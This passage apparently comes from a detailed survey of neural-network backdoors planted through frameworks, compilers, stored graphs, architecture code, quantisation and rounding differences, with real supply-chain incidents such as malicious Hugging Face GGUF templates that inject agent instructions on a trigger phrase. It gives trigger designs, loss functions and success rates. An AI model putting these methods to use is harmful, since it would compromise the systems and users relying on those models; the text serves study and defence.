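The trigger is a particular sequence of ordinary images, none of which carries a pattern or sticker. An ordinary image classifier couldn't respond to this trigger by itself because it processes each image separately, but the framework running it can keep a record of earlier images. Any single clean image still gets its normal prediction, so tests that submit images one at a time are unlikely to find the backdoor.

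Wang and colleagues report success rates of up to 100% on several benchmarks and frameworks, with minimal loss of accuracy. One framework can hold several backdoors that don't interfere with one another, and the attacker can change their behaviour at any time, whereas changing a backdoor in the weights requires changing the weights again. The sequence may be awkward to deliver on a busy service, because other customers' pictures could arrive in between unless the framework tracks each customer separately.

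### Changing weights as they load

Other attacks on deployed models do change the weights, but only the copy in the computer's memory. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) presents one for an attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its weights. This is a modest requirement because many products use standard architectures. The attacker also needs a few unlabelled images of the kind the network handles.

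The attacker first trains a very narrow network, often just one channel wide, to detect the trigger. If S(x) is its output for a clean image and S(x*) its output for the same image with the trigger, training minimises the average of

S(x)² + λ·(S(x*) − a)²

The first term keeps the output near zero on clean images. The second pushes it towards a large number a, such as 20, when the trigger is present, and λ sets the balance between the two.

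The attacker then overwrites a path of the same shape through the victim's network, zeroes the weights linking it to neighbouring neurons, and connects its output to the logit of the target class. Suppose an image gives the correct class a logit of 12 and the target class a logit of 3. The trigger raises the target's logit by about 20, to about 23, so the network picks the target class. Any path works, because large networks usually have spare capacity. In VGG-16, a common image network, the replacement took up less than 0.05% of the model.

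Qi and colleagues tested seven combinations of architecture and dataset, repeating each attack ten times. The median attack success rate was above 99% for every combination, but the loss of clean accuracy varied with the size of the network. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, VGG-16 lost 0.24 percentage points, while MobileNet-V2, a compact network designed for phones, lost 9.37. On ImageNet, VGG-16 lost 1.28 points and MobileNet-V2 lost 13.56. An owner would probably notice a loss as large as MobileNet-V2's. They also trained versions that recognised a printed trigger in real scenes, including one seen through a beer glass, but they give only example photographs of these and no success rate.

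The simplest way to make the swap is to edit the model file, but checking the file's hash would reveal the change. Qi and colleagues also demonstrated a version on Windows and Linux in which malicious software intercepts the request to open the file and supplies altered weights, leaving the file on disk unchanged. The attacker must first get code running on the victim's device, and Qi and colleagues suggest that an ordinary computer virus could spread the attack between devices.

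### Changing weights in a running program

*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that overwrites some of a model's weights in memory while the model is running. The attacker needs administrator rights on the machine and must know the model's architecture and weights. For a mass-market product, the attacker could obtain the architecture and weights by buying a copy and reverse-engineering its software.

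Costales and colleagues wanted to change as few weights as possible, because sending a whole new model to the victim's machine might attract attention. They made a training set that included examples with the trigger and computed the average gradient for each weight. A large gradient suggests that changing the weight would help a lot in teaching the network the backdoor. They then retrained only the weights with the largest gradients in each layer.

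The table shows what happened when they changed one block of 100 neighbouring weights in each layer.

| Task | Weights in the network | Clean accuracy | Triggered inputs given the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect malicious PDFs | 107,400 | 96.5% → 95.7% | 54.1% → 97.3% |
| Read handwritten digits | 3.3 million | 99.2% → 98.2% | 8.9% → 98.6% |
| Recognise small photographs | 45.9 million | 95.0% → 92.9% | 9.9% → 97.0% |
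| Steer a car | 2.1 million | 98.1% → 100.0% | 33.2% → 99.9% |

The PDF detector's trigger was an author field of a certain length combined with a certain number of images, and it made the network classify malicious files as harmless. Costales and colleagues counted any steering angle within 30 degrees of the right one as correct, which makes the steering results look better than they are. Clean accuracy rose in that test because the original network benefited from further training.

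In the photograph network, altering 1,000 weights spread over four layers, about 0.002% of the total, produced the attacker's answer on 92.8% of triggered images and left accuracy on clean images at 92.2%. With only 1% of the training data and 1,000 altered weights in each layer, the attack produced the attacker's answer on more than 93% of triggered inputs in three of the four tasks and on 89.4% in the PDF task.

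Restarting the program normally reloads the original weights from disk, which removes the backdoor unless the attacker's software is still present and repeats the change. Some other attacks alter memory by physical means and don't need administrator rights.

Someone with administrator rights can already steal files or shut the machine down, but may still have reasons to alter the model. Costales and colleagues argue that investigators can eventually work out what malicious code does, while perhaps nobody could tell what a few hundred altered weights are for. Qi and colleagues add that antivirus programs are likely to ignore changes to model files. Neither argument covers the program that alters the weights, which is ordinary malicious code that security software might catch.

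### What has happened outside the laboratory

In December 2022, an outsider got malicious code into test versions of PyTorch. These "nightly" versions relied on a package, torchtriton, which the project kept on its own server. The outsider uploaded a package with the same name to PyPI, the public index of Python software, and Python's installer gave the public version priority. According to PyTorch, Linux users who installed a nightly version through this installer between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package. It ran only if the user's code imported it, which PyTorch doesn't do by default. When it ran, it uploaded system details, login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. The stable releases were unaffected. The package's creator denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data (Wiz, 2022).

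Attackers hijacked several genuine machine-learning packages in 2026. They twice compromised LiteLLM, a library that gives programs a common way to call different language models. *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) describes two March releases containing a program that stole passwords and access keys. In one of them, the program ran even if the user never imported LiteLLM. PyPI blocked the package within hours. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers used stolen GitHub access tokens to publish malicious copies again in October. These copies also stole credentials and could download and run further code, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (The Hacker News, 2026). "Backdoor" in that headline means remote access to a computer, not hidden behaviour in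 a model.

On 30 April, attackers who had taken over a publisher's account released two versions of PyTorch Lightning, a widely used library for training models. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) describes code that collected developers' credentials and published infected versions of packages. In November, attackers compromised Microsoft's agent-framework, a package for building AI agents. OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (2026) found that two releases searched the machine for credentials and requested new access tokens for cloud services. Both releases came from the genuine publishing account, so checking the publisher's name would not have exposed the tampering.

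Also in November, a researcher who scanned about 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, found five malicious models (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). They were in GGUF, a file format that people often use to run language models on their own computers. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times, though some may have done so more than once.

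Two attackers were responsible. One hid a remote-control program for Windows after the weights in two files, where the software never reads when it loads a model. This attacker later changed the chat templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command. If the user ran it, the command would unpack and start the program. The other attacker's templates inserted a fake system instruction if the user's message contained a trigger phrase. The instruction was for an AI agent to download and run a script. This second design is a true backdoor, with a trigger and a payload, but it does not change the weights or the arithmetic.

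As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a case outside a laboratory in which someone used a tampered framework or library to alter a model's arithmetic and plant a backdoor. The hijacked packages could have given attackers a way to do this, since their code ran on developers' machines, but the known payloads stole data or ran other malicious software. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because a program that occasionally changes a label doesn't have to send data anywhere, as a password stealer does, and so doesn't leave that trace for investigators to find.

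The closest known case is a dispute over sabotage at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The company confirmed in 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for having "maliciously interfered" with model training, as Fortune (2024) reported. It then sued the intern for 8 million yuan over alleged code tampering in a research project, but said its official projects were not affected, according to TechNode (2024). A court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, as Huxiu notes in *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026). ByteDance has appealed, and the case was still open in October 2026, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

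That month, five people made more specific allegations under their own names. According to Huxiu, they accuse the former intern of reversing an optimiser so that it increased the error, secretly doubling the size of each training step, and adding noise to the weights of a text-processing network. iFeng's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) reports a further allegation that scripts replaced PyTorch files and restored their original modification times. The former intern denies poisoning any models and admits only to stopping or freezing another intern's programs about five times over ten days. iFeng stresses that the allegations come from one side. If they are true, someone altered the arithmetic of real training runs to make training fail, without adding a trigger for later use.

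## Compilers and computation graphs that add a hidden branch

Reading a framework's source code is not enough to rule out a backdoor, because the compiler can insert one. Ken Thompson made this argument about software in general in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described altering a C compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added a second one that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete the malicious lines from the source, and compiling it with the tampered compiler would still produce another tampered compiler.

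Clifford and colleagues applied part of this idea to neural networks in an attack called ImpNet. They tampered with TVM, a widely used neural network compiler, so that it added a backdoor to a clean model. Unlike Thompson's compiler, theirs does not copy the tampering into new versions of itself.

### Where the branch goes in

A compiler translates, or "lowers", a model in steps, from a graph whose nodes are the operations, through more detailed versions, to machine code. Even a compiler without a backdoor can change the results slightly through rounding.

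Clifford and colleagues added their backdoor at the graph stage, where the compiler handles both the model's input and its output. A few extra nodes can form a second path from input to output that bypasses every layer. Later compilation steps then optimise these nodes along with the rest of the graph.

An attacker who contributes only the code for one kind of chip doesn't control the graph stage and has to work at a lower level. For this attacker, Clifford and colleagues sketched a backdoor that runs in parallel with the model and, when the trigger is present, finishes last and overwrites the model's answer. They couldn't get this version to work because TVM's compiled code ran the two one after the other.

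### A trigger made of repetition

ImpNet's trigger is a pattern of repeated values. The attacker chooses a mask, which is a list of M ones and zeros, s_1 to s_M. An input x sets off the backdoor if there is some value A and some starting offset Δ such that, for every i from 1 to M,

x_(i+Δ) = A where s_i = 1, and x_(i+Δ) ≠ A where s_i = 0

Suppose the mask is 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. The words "and trains stop and buses and" match it because "and" appears in the first, fourth and sixth places and nowhere else. These six words can come anywhere in a longer text. The attacker doesn't have to fix A in advance, so "the" in the same three places would also match.

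Clifford and colleagues tested this on a model that flags harmful text. The model classified a threat to blow up buses as harmless when the "and"s were the right distances apart. It also classified a passage from *Nineteen Eighty-Four* about beatings as harmless after the researchers inserted blank braille characters, which look like spaces in many typefaces. The software that splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) replaced each word containing such a character with the same "unknown" token, which served as A. This method works on any text, but the braille characters are easier for a defender to notice.

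For images, the mask covers a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in each of the three colour channels, and A becomes three values, one per channel. The attacker picks a patch with little contrast and finds its average red, green and blue. Following the mask, the attacker then sets each colour value in the patch either to its channel's average or to one step away from it, a change too small to see.

The detector slides a window across the input and returns "true" if the contents match the mask at any position. The compiled model then has to choose between its own answer and the attacker's. Clifford and colleagues do this with arithmetic, by converting "true" or "false" into a number t, which is 1 or 0, and multiplying. One way to write the result is

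output = t·m + (1 − t)·f(x)

Here f(x) is the model's own list of logits and m is the attacker's. If f(x) is (12, 3) and m is (0, 20), the output is (12, 3) without the trigger and (0, 20) with it.

### How hard the trigger is to guess

Clifford and colleagues measure how hard a trigger is to guess by its entropy, the number of correct yes-or-no guesses needed to identify it. They assume the defender already knows what kind of trigger to look for. Each extra bit of entropy doubles the number of possibilities.

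For the text trigger, they suppose the defender knows that it uses seven "and"s and that each separation has nine equally likely values. That gives 9^7 = 4,782,969 possible patterns, and

log2(9^7) = 7 × log2(9) ≈ 7 × 3.17 ≈ 22.2 bits

In the image trigger, each of the 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 colour values either equals A or doesn't. There are 2^300 possible masks, so the entropy is 300 bits.

Now suppose a defender tries a million patterns of the right kind:

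| Trigger | Possible patterns | Chance that a million different guesses include the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4,782,969 | 1,000,000 ÷ 4,782,969 ≈ 21% |
| Image | 2^300 ≈ 2 × 10^90 | about 5 × 10^−85 |

If the defender guesses at random and sometimes repeats a pattern, the chance of finding the text trigger falls to about 19%. A single photograph contains many overlapping patches, so it may test tens of thousands of masks at once, but the chance of finding the image trigger is still effectively zero.

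The text trigger may be weaker than this calculation suggests. Seven "and"s have only six gaps between them, so unless the mask also fixes the distance to something before the first "and" or after the last, there are only 9^6 = 531,441 patterns (about 19 bits), and a million different guesses would cover them all.

Clifford and colleagues call ImpNet "blackbox-undetectable", meaning that a defender can't find it by feeding the model inputs and watching its outputs. The claim is convincing for the image trigger but less so for the text trigger. A defender who knew the kind of trigger and could test 1,000 patterns a second would try all 4.8 million in about 80 minutes. Clifford and colleagues describe the text trigger's 22 bits as enough to fend off "a casual defender". Ordinary testing is still very unlikely to set it off by accident, and they found no match for it in all of Wikipedia.

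### What the compiled program reveals

ImpNet's detector makes an exact comparison instead of learning to recognise a pattern, so it has no training errors. This is why ImpNet has a 100% attack success rate and leaves clean accuracy unchanged. In Clifford and colleagues' own comparison, two earlier image backdoors have the same average scores as ImpNet after rounding. ImpNet's main advantage is that the backdoor is absent from the training data, the weights and the original architecture. The backdoor also had a negligible effect on speed.

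To see what an inspector might find, Clifford and colleagues compiled BERT, a language model, with the tampered compiler and examined the result in Ghidra, which turns machine code back into something closer to source code. The program's top-level structure was unchanged, but one function now called three extra functions, which added about 600 lines to its 12,000. The whole program had tens of thousands of lines.

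The names of the extra functions described what they did, and one mentioned a sliding window. But names alone don't prove there is a backdoor, and an attacker who distributes a compiled model can remove them. Even in this program, Ghidra found no proper name for 114 functions. Clifford and colleagues conclude that inspectors could find the backdoor if they knew the precise attack, but that finding it is otherwise intractable. They see provenance, a verifiable record of how each part of the program was made, as the only real solution.

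### Where ImpNet is fragile

The exact comparison that prevents false alarms also makes the image trigger easy to break. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and the trigger consists of colour differences of a single step. If compression makes two different values equal, or two equal values different, the patch no longer matches the mask, and one wrong value among the 300 is enough to cause this. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that compression or random noise could disable this version of ImpNet, though they didn't measure how often. They suggest that a sturdier trigger is possible but didn't build one.

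The image trigger therefore suits an attacker who can submit an exact digital file to a system that doesn't recompress it. An attacker showing a printed picture to someone else's camera could hardly control every colour value to within one step. The text trigger is more reliable because systems usually store and send text unchanged.

The attacker also needs control of the compiler, or of the part of it that targets one kind of chip. If users download a model that the attacker has already compiled, Clifford and colleagues concede that other kinds of backdoor would be just as easy to distribute. In that case, ImpNet's advantages are that it is harder to detect and doesn't affect clean inputs.

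### Changing a compiled model in a phone app

*DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on a model that has already been compiled, so it doesn't require a tampered compiler. The attacker takes the model out of a phone app, recovers its graph, adds a branch from input to output and puts the model back, without needing the training data or any prior knowledge of the model. The branch combines the model's original answer with the attacker's by multiplication and addition, much as ImpNet does. Li and colleagues explain that networks normally have no "if" statement because training needs operations with usable gradients. A finished model needs no more training, so the attacker can add an abrupt switch.

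DeepPayload's detector is a small neural network with 30,625 parameters that looks for a real object in a camera's view. Li and colleagues trained one for each of three objects: a warning icon on a phone screen, a handwritten letter T and a face mask. They started with five photographs of each object, then pasted resized, distorted and rotated copies into thousands of ordinary pictures. To test the detectors, they asked 30 people to take 12 photographs each, a quarter of them without any of the objects.

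The attack success rate was 89.3% for the warning icon, 73.2% for the face mask and 58.1% for the letter T. The 93.5% success rate in the paper's abstract is the detector's overall accuracy for the icon, which also counts photographs it correctly ignored.

The detector also mistakes some clean pictures for ones containing the trigger. Across five common image classifiers, the added branch reduced accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points and took up to 1.3 milliseconds per image. DeepPayload tolerates the variation in real photographs, but it misses some triggers and raises false alarms, errors that ImpNet's exact comparison avoids.

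Li and colleagues also tried the attack on 116 Android apps that contained neural networks. They counted it as successful if the app still ran normally with the altered model, which 54 did, including a payment app with more than 100 million downloads. They demonstrated the payload in only a few of these. A traffic-sign app identified a stop sign with a sticker as "no stopping", and a cash-recognition app for blind people identified a marked 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints. Of the 62 failures, 34 were apps protected against repackaging, often by a check of the developer's digital signature. Most of the others involved file formats or inputs that the researchers' tool didn't support.

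### Changing the stored graph

Many developers save models in ONNX, a format that stores the graph and the weights together and works with many frameworks. Loading a pickle file can run arbitrary code, but loading an ONNX file doesn't, so people often regard ONNX as safe. In *ShadowLogic*, Wickens, Schulz and Bonner (2024) showed that an attacker can add a backdoor to the graph itself. All three worked for HiddenLayer, a company that sells tools for scanning models.

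Their first example was ResNet, a common image classifier. They added nodes that check for pure red pixels and, if any are present, force the answer "tench", a kind of fish. The model labelled all 11 pictures they marked with a red square as tench, while the unmarked originals kept their normal labels. In another version, the trigger was the model's own answer, and the added nodes changed every "German shepherd" label to "Pomeranian".

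They also altered YOLO, a program that finds objects in video, so that it didn't report a person when it also detected a cup in the same scene. This trigger doesn't require any change to the picture.

The language model Phi-3 needed a more complicated branch because it produces one token at a time and receives the full prompt only at the first step. After that, it relies on a cache of numbers from earlier steps. When the added nodes detect the trigger phrase in the prompt, they write a marker into the cache. At each later step, they check for the marker and, if it is there, replace the model's next token with the next one in a sentence the attacker has prepared. Wickens and colleagues showed that these designs work but gave no success rates from larger tests.

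In *Persistent Backdoors*, another HiddenLayer article, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) measured what happens when the victim fine-tunes the model (trains it further on new data). They used a small network that detects whether a picture contains a person, with a red square as the trigger and "no person" as the payload. For comparison, they planted the same backdoor in another copy by poisoning its training data.

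| Model | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| Branch in the graph | 76.8% | 100% |
| Branch in the graph, after fine-tuning | 77.4% | 100% |
| Poisoned data | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Poisoned data, after fine-tuning | 77.3% | 35.7% |

Fine-tuning removed the effect of the poisoned backdoor, since the network without a backdoor scored 36.2%. Ring and Divyanshu write only that fine-tuning more than halved the backdoor's success. The comparison also overstates ShadowLogic's advantage, because the poisoned backdoor was weak from the start. Gu and colleagues used poisoned data to make a network misread more than 90% of stop signs that carried the trigger.

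The branch also kept working after Ring and Divyanshu converted the model from PyTorch to ONNX and then to TensorRT, Nvidia's format for running models quickly on its GPUs. A faithful converter preserves what the graph computes, including anything an attacker has added.

The payload can also affect other users. Services often process several users' requests together in a batch to use the hardware more efficiently. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) added a branch to language models in ONNX format. With this branch, an attacker whose prompt begins with the trigger can receive the answer meant for another user in the batch, or replace it with one of their own. Both payloads copy data directly from one place in the batch to another, so they always work once the trigger fires. A third payload pushes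 the model's activations in a chosen direction and can make it repeat the victim's question. It is less reliable because the attacker can't fully control what the model writes.

### Putting the backdoor in the design

A developer who copies only a network's code and trains new weights from scratch discards any backdoor in the old weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* describes a backdoor that survives this retraining because it is part of the network's design. The attacker publishes code for a network with an extra connection from the input image to a late layer. The trigger detector on this connection has to read the original image because nobody can predict before training how the other layers will change the trigger.

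The trigger is a checkerboard of 3 by 3 pixels. Let p be a pixel's brightness, from −1 for black to 1 for white. For each 3-by-3 patch, the detector calculates

A = average of (e^p − 1)^10 × average of (e^(−p) − 1)^10

The numbers in this formula are the paper's settings for a simpler version of the detector. A white pixel contributes about 224 to the first average and 0.01 to the second, and a black pixel does the reverse. An all-white patch therefore gives A ≈ 224 × 0.01, or about 2.3. A checkerboard with five white pixels and four black ones gives about 125 × 100, or roughly 12,400. The network adds this large number to its activations, which ruins the answer.

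The attacker can't choose which wrong answer the network gives, because that depends on weights that don't exist yet. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the best of 50 networks with the backdoor had 80.2% accuracy without the trigger, compared with 81.4% for a network without the backdoor. With the trigger, accuracy fell to 10.0%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

To test whether the backdoor survived retraining, the researchers randomised all the weights and trained the network to recognise faces instead. The trigger still reduced accuracy to about an eighth of its normal value, which is the level of chance. Backdoors planted through poisoned data or direct changes to the weights disappeared. However, an architectural backdoor can fail if it often fires on ordinary training images, because the network may then learn to cancel it out.

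The checkerboard is visible to anyone who looks closely. In *A Backdoor Attack Scheme with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a trigger that changes each colour value by at most one step out of 255. The detector multiplies the values by a constant, rounds them and counts how many results are even. The attacker adjusts the image so that nearly all the results are even. When every image from five of CIFAR-10's ten classes carried the trigger, accuracy fell from 81% to 41%, roughly the drop expected if the network misclassified nearly all the triggered images. Like ImpNet's trigger, this one depends on exact pixel values, so JPEG compression would probably damage it too.

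How an owner can get rid of these backdoors depends on where the attacker put them:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | If the owner trains the tampered model further | If the owner rebuilds from the original code and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImpNet | The compiler | The backdoor returns when the same compiler is used again | It returns unless the owner changes compiler |
| DeepPayload | A compiled model | Not tested | It disappears |
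| ShadowLogic | The stored graph | It survived fine-tuning; training from scratch was not tested | It disappears |
| Architectural backdoor | The code that defines the network | It survived fine-tuning and training from scratch | It returns, because the original code contains it |

The last column assumes the owner still has the original files. Someone who downloaded the model from a public site may have only the tampered copy.

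### Have such backdoors appeared on public model sites?

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey by Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), gives conflicting accounts of findings by the security company Protect AI. In one place, it describes them as the "first confirmed examples" of backdoors that a compiler or export tool had added to published models. Elsewhere, it calls them suspicious and notes that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the hidden branches.

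According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025), the company's scanner flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues of every kind in 51,700 models on Hugging Face, including files that could run code when someone loads them. Childress and colleagues write that the scanner flagged these issues for graphs resembling architectural backdoors. Protect AI says that it found "additional architectural backdoors", but it doesn't say how many or give examples.

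Childress and colleagues cite a page explaining the scanner's warning about ONNX files as evidence for the claim of confirmed cases. The current version, Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT ONNX 200*, describes how such a backdoor works in general but mentions no actual case. According to the page, the backdoor is typically a parallel path from the model's input to its output. Networks without a backdoor can also have unusual paths, so a warning based on the graph's shape may be wrong.

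In *security warning on model.onnx*, a Hugging Face user called hugging-joe asked Minish Lab about a warning on one of its models. Minish Lab replied that it believed the warning was a false positive, probably caused by the model's unconventional design, and linked to the code it had used to create the file. The same warning appears in Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC*, which reports a July 2026 scan of a model published under Nvidia's name. The scan rates the model "suspicious" but identifies neither a trigger nor a payload.

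Küchler and colleagues found more than 200 models on Hugging Face that let one user's input affect another user's results in the same batch. The cause was dynamic quantisation, which chooses how to round numbers based on the values it receives. In these models, those values came from the whole batch. The leak was unintended and had no trigger, so these models did not contain backdoors.

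## Backdoors that rely on rounding differences between honest machines

In these attacks, the attacker tampers with the model but not with the hardware or the compiler, which Clifford and colleagues targeted in ImpNet. Honest machines round numbers in slightly different ways, and the attacker chooses weights that turn these tiny differences into a different answer. The model therefore passes its owner's tests, then misbehaves only after compilation or only on certain chips.

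The attacker has to change the weights before the owner receives them, for instance by publishing a model for download, but needs no access to the owner's machines. Comparing the file's hash at testing and deployment doesn't expose the backdoor, because the owner tests and deploys the same file.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation that keeps a fixed number of leading digits and an exponent for the scale. The 32-bit version keeps about seven decimal digits. Between roughly 67 million and 134 million, it can represent only multiples of 8, so the computer rounds any other number to the nearest multiple.

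As a result, the order of an addition can change the answer. In 32-bit arithmetic,

(10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 1

10^8 + (−10^8 + 1) = 0

In the second sum, −10^8 + 1 should be −99,999,999, but the nearest available number is −100,000,000, so the 1 disappears. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative. The result also depends on how many digits the machine keeps. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which equals 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

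A matrix multiplication adds up long lists of products. To save time, a GPU splits each list among many small processors and then combines their partial sums. GPUs of different designs can group the numbers differently, which can change the rounding error in the total. Möller and colleagues show this with a 100 by 100 table in which every number is 0.01. The squares of these numbers should add up to exactly 1, but an Nvidia A100 gives 0.99999994 and an Nvidia H100 gives 0.99999905.

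Differences of this size seldom matter, because a classifier's label depends only on which logit is highest. If the top two logits are 12 and 3, changing either by a millionth doesn't change the label. An attacker can make these differences matter by bringing the top two logits for a chosen input so close together that rounding determines which is higher, or by building a network that amplifies the rounding difference before it reaches the output.

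### Quantisation as an earlier and coarser method

Quantisation rounds numbers far more coarsely than a change in the order of addition does, and researchers had already used it to switch on backdoors. Suppose a neuron has weights 0.6 and −0.4, and both its inputs are 1. It outputs 0.2, but it would output 1 if quantisation rounded the weights to 1 and 0. Real formats round more finely, but an attacker who knows the rounding rule can still choose weights whose rounding errors together activate a backdoor.

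*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) describes a way to train a model so that its backdoor becomes active when the model is quantised. The loss penalises the full-precision model for giving triggered images the attacker's label, and penalises the quantised model for not doing so. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 9% to 29% before quantisation and 96% to 100% after quantisation to four bits. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes a backdoor that becomes active when the owner converts the model with the default settings of TensorFlow Lite or PyTorch Mobile, two standard tools.

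In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), a backdoor of this kind succeeded more than 90% of the time at eight bits, so four bits are not necessary. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) reports that researchers have also extended the idea to language models, where quantisation alone can set off harmful behaviour without a trigger in the text.

All these attacks assume an honest quantisation tool. In *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put the attack in the quantisation step instead. Their method adds a backdoor to a clean model by picking out critical weights and choosing whether to round each one up or down.

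An owner has a clear reason to retest a model after quantising it, because people expect quantisation to change the weights. The reason to retest after compiling it is less obvious, because people generally assume that a compiler preserves the model's behaviour.

### A backdoor that compilation switches on

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, ask whether an official, unmodified compiler can turn a harmless model into one with a backdoor. They define three ways a compiled model could be equivalent to the original. To test which hold in practice, they compile three image classifiers with three compilers, on a CPU and a GPU, and compare the outputs for 100 randomly chosen test images.

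| Kind of equivalence | What must match | For which inputs | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The score of every class | All possible inputs | Failed in every setting |
| Decision | The predicted label | All possible inputs | Testing can't establish it |
| Observable decision | The predicted label | A finite sample | Held in every setting |

The original and compiled models' scores differed by less than a millionth, partly because compilers merge steps to save time. In Chen and colleagues' example, the original model computes ((0.1·x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 and the compiled one computes 0.1·x + 0.2. These formulas are algebraically equal but round differently. An owner who compares the two models' labels on a sample will see perfect agreement, even if an attacker has made the labels disagree on other inputs.

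Chen and colleagues' attack, DcL-BD, splits the network at its first activation layer into M1, the part before the split, and M2, the rest. The attacker first searches for a trigger, a small patch in the corner of the image, that makes M1's outputs larger than any clean image does. The attacker then looks for a threshold, V, that triggered images exceed in the compiled network but not in the original. At first, the attacker requires the threshold to work for more than 95% of images in at least one position. If no threshold does, the attacker lowers the requirement in steps of five percentage points.

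Suppose a triggered image gives one neuron the value 5.0000005 in the compiled network and 4.9999995 in the original, while clean images never take it above 4. Subtracting a threshold of 5 leaves 0.0000005 in the compiled network and −0.0000005 in the original. ReLU zeroes negative numbers, so the neuron is active only when the compiled network receives a triggered image. Its output is tiny, so the layers in M2 have to magnify it.

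The attacker therefore retrains M2 to minimise the sum of four losses:

ℓ = L(M2(M1(x) − V), y) + L(M2(M1(x*) − V), y) + L(M2(C1(x) − V), y) + L(M2(C1(x*) − V), ỹ)

Here x is a clean image, x* is the same image with the trigger, y is the correct label and ỹ is the attacker's label. C1 is the compiled version of M1. The first three terms reward the correct label. Only the last term, which covers triggered images in the compiled network, rewards the attacker's label. A compiled program usually can't supply gradients, so Chen and colleagues train M2 in its original form and rely on the compiled M2 behaving almost identically.

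The experiments covered six image classifiers, two for each of three datasets, with PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime, on an Intel CPU and an Nvidia GPU. The table gives the range of attack success rates across all these combinations.

| Dataset | Success expected by chance | Before compilation | After compilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 10% | 9.7–10.8% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 1% | 1.0–1.5% | 99.9–100% |
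| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.5% | 0.6–1.9% | 96.6–100% |

The abstract gives 100% for the last column, which is slightly too high. On clean images, the uncompiled and compiled models agreed on at least 99.9% of labels. Four backdoor detectors gave the uncompiled models scores similar to those of clean models. The attack lowered accuracy by 0.3 to about 3 percentage points relative to a clean model, but an owner who downloads the model has no clean version to compare it with.

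The backdoor needs the threshold to stay hidden. When Chen and colleagues left it out, the trigger worked 66% of the time both before and after compilation, so an ordinary test with the trigger would have exposed the backdoor.

The attacker may not know which compiler the victim will use. A backdoor prepared for one compiler and processor sometimes worked on others, though success varied widely between models. In one version of a CIFAR-100 model, the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time in every setting. The attacker can also aim for a backdoor that works in only one setting. In one model, the backdoor succeeded 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU and about 10.8% of the time, close to chance, in the other five settings.

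Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor but did not always remove it. In the two CIFAR-10 models, the attack's success rate after compilation fell from 100% to 24.4% and 18.4%, still above the 10% for a clean model. In a CIFAR-100 model it fell to 4.8%, compared with 1.1% for a clean one.

Formal verification proves that a network has some property for every input in a given range, rather than testing only a sample. These proofs typically assume exact arithmetic, and *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding errors can invalidate them. Szász and colleagues later built networks whose backdoors respond to the order or precision of the arithmetic. For example, a neuron that computed 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 would give 0 at one precision and 1 at another, so it could act as a switch. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. Unless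 all machines give bit-for-bit identical results, a proof has to account for the machine that will run the model.

### Near-ties in popular models

Chen and colleagues also looked for inputs that change label on compilation in models nobody had doctored. They took 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, including a Microsoft image classifier with more than 220 million downloads, and compiled them with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU. Starting from 100 ordinary photographs, they adjusted the images to minimise

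(highest logit − second-highest logit)²

If the original and compiled models then gave an adjusted image different labels, the researchers began replacing its least important pixels with random values. They stopped when the two models labeled fewer than 80% of the resulting images differently. They call the remaining pixels a "natural trigger" and found one in 31 of the 100 models.

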